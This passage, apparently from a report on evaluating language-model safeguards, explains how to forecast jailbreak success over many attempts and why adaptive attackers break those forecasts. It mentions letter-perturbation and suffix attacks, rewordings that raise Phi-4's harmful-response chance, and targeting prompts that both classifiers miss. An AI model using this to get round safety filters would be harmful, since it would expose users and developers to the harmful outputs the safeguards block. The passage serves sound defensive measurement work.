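If 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80 percent should succeed within 1,000. Using each request's observed success rate instead would predict that a request that failed all 100 attempts will never succeed.

The researchers tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using 159 requests from HarmBench. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict results for 1,000, their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the face-value method. The forecasts were accurate, but 100 attempts on each of 159 requests is 15,900 tests. In one case with ten attempts per request, the forecast for 50 attempts was 93.05 percent and the true figure was 93.3 percent.

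The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Randomly altering letters and capitals succeeded less often on GPT-4.1-mini than a trained suffix generator when each had one attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds, because under a beta distribution no request has exactly zero chance of success. If a defence blocks some requests completely, the forecast for very large *N* will be too high.

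### Attackers who adapt

Each of these estimates applies only to a stated source of prompts, and an attacker can use a different one. In the three-region example, the overall rate of 6.6 percent is accurate for ordinary users, but an attacker who knows which prompts both classifiers label unsafe will succeed 90 percent of the time if the developer hasn't blocked them. Weighting in a sense makes this mismatch worse, because it correctly gives almost no weight to prompts that ordinary users never send.

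Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request, keeping roughly the same meaning and not trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the most effective rewording. A developer with an accurate estimate for only the original wording would know almost nothing about the risk from an attacker who tried all 25 rewordings.

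The extrapolations have the same weakness. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and its simulated adversaries don't adapt. Feng and colleagues account for an attacker who keeps trying but not one who learns. An attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed with each attempt, so a forecast that assumes fixed chances will be too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge.

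Nazeri and colleagues' lower bound holds up better against adaptive attackers. If a prompt draws a harmful response at least 0.1 percent of the time, an attacker can match that rate by sending the same prompt. Finding a better prompt would raise the rate, which could then exceed an upper limit. To learn anything about adaptive attackers, a team has to let red-teamers adapt their attacks and report their success rate separately, along with the number of attempts, what the red-teamers knew about the defences and whether they could see the model's weights.
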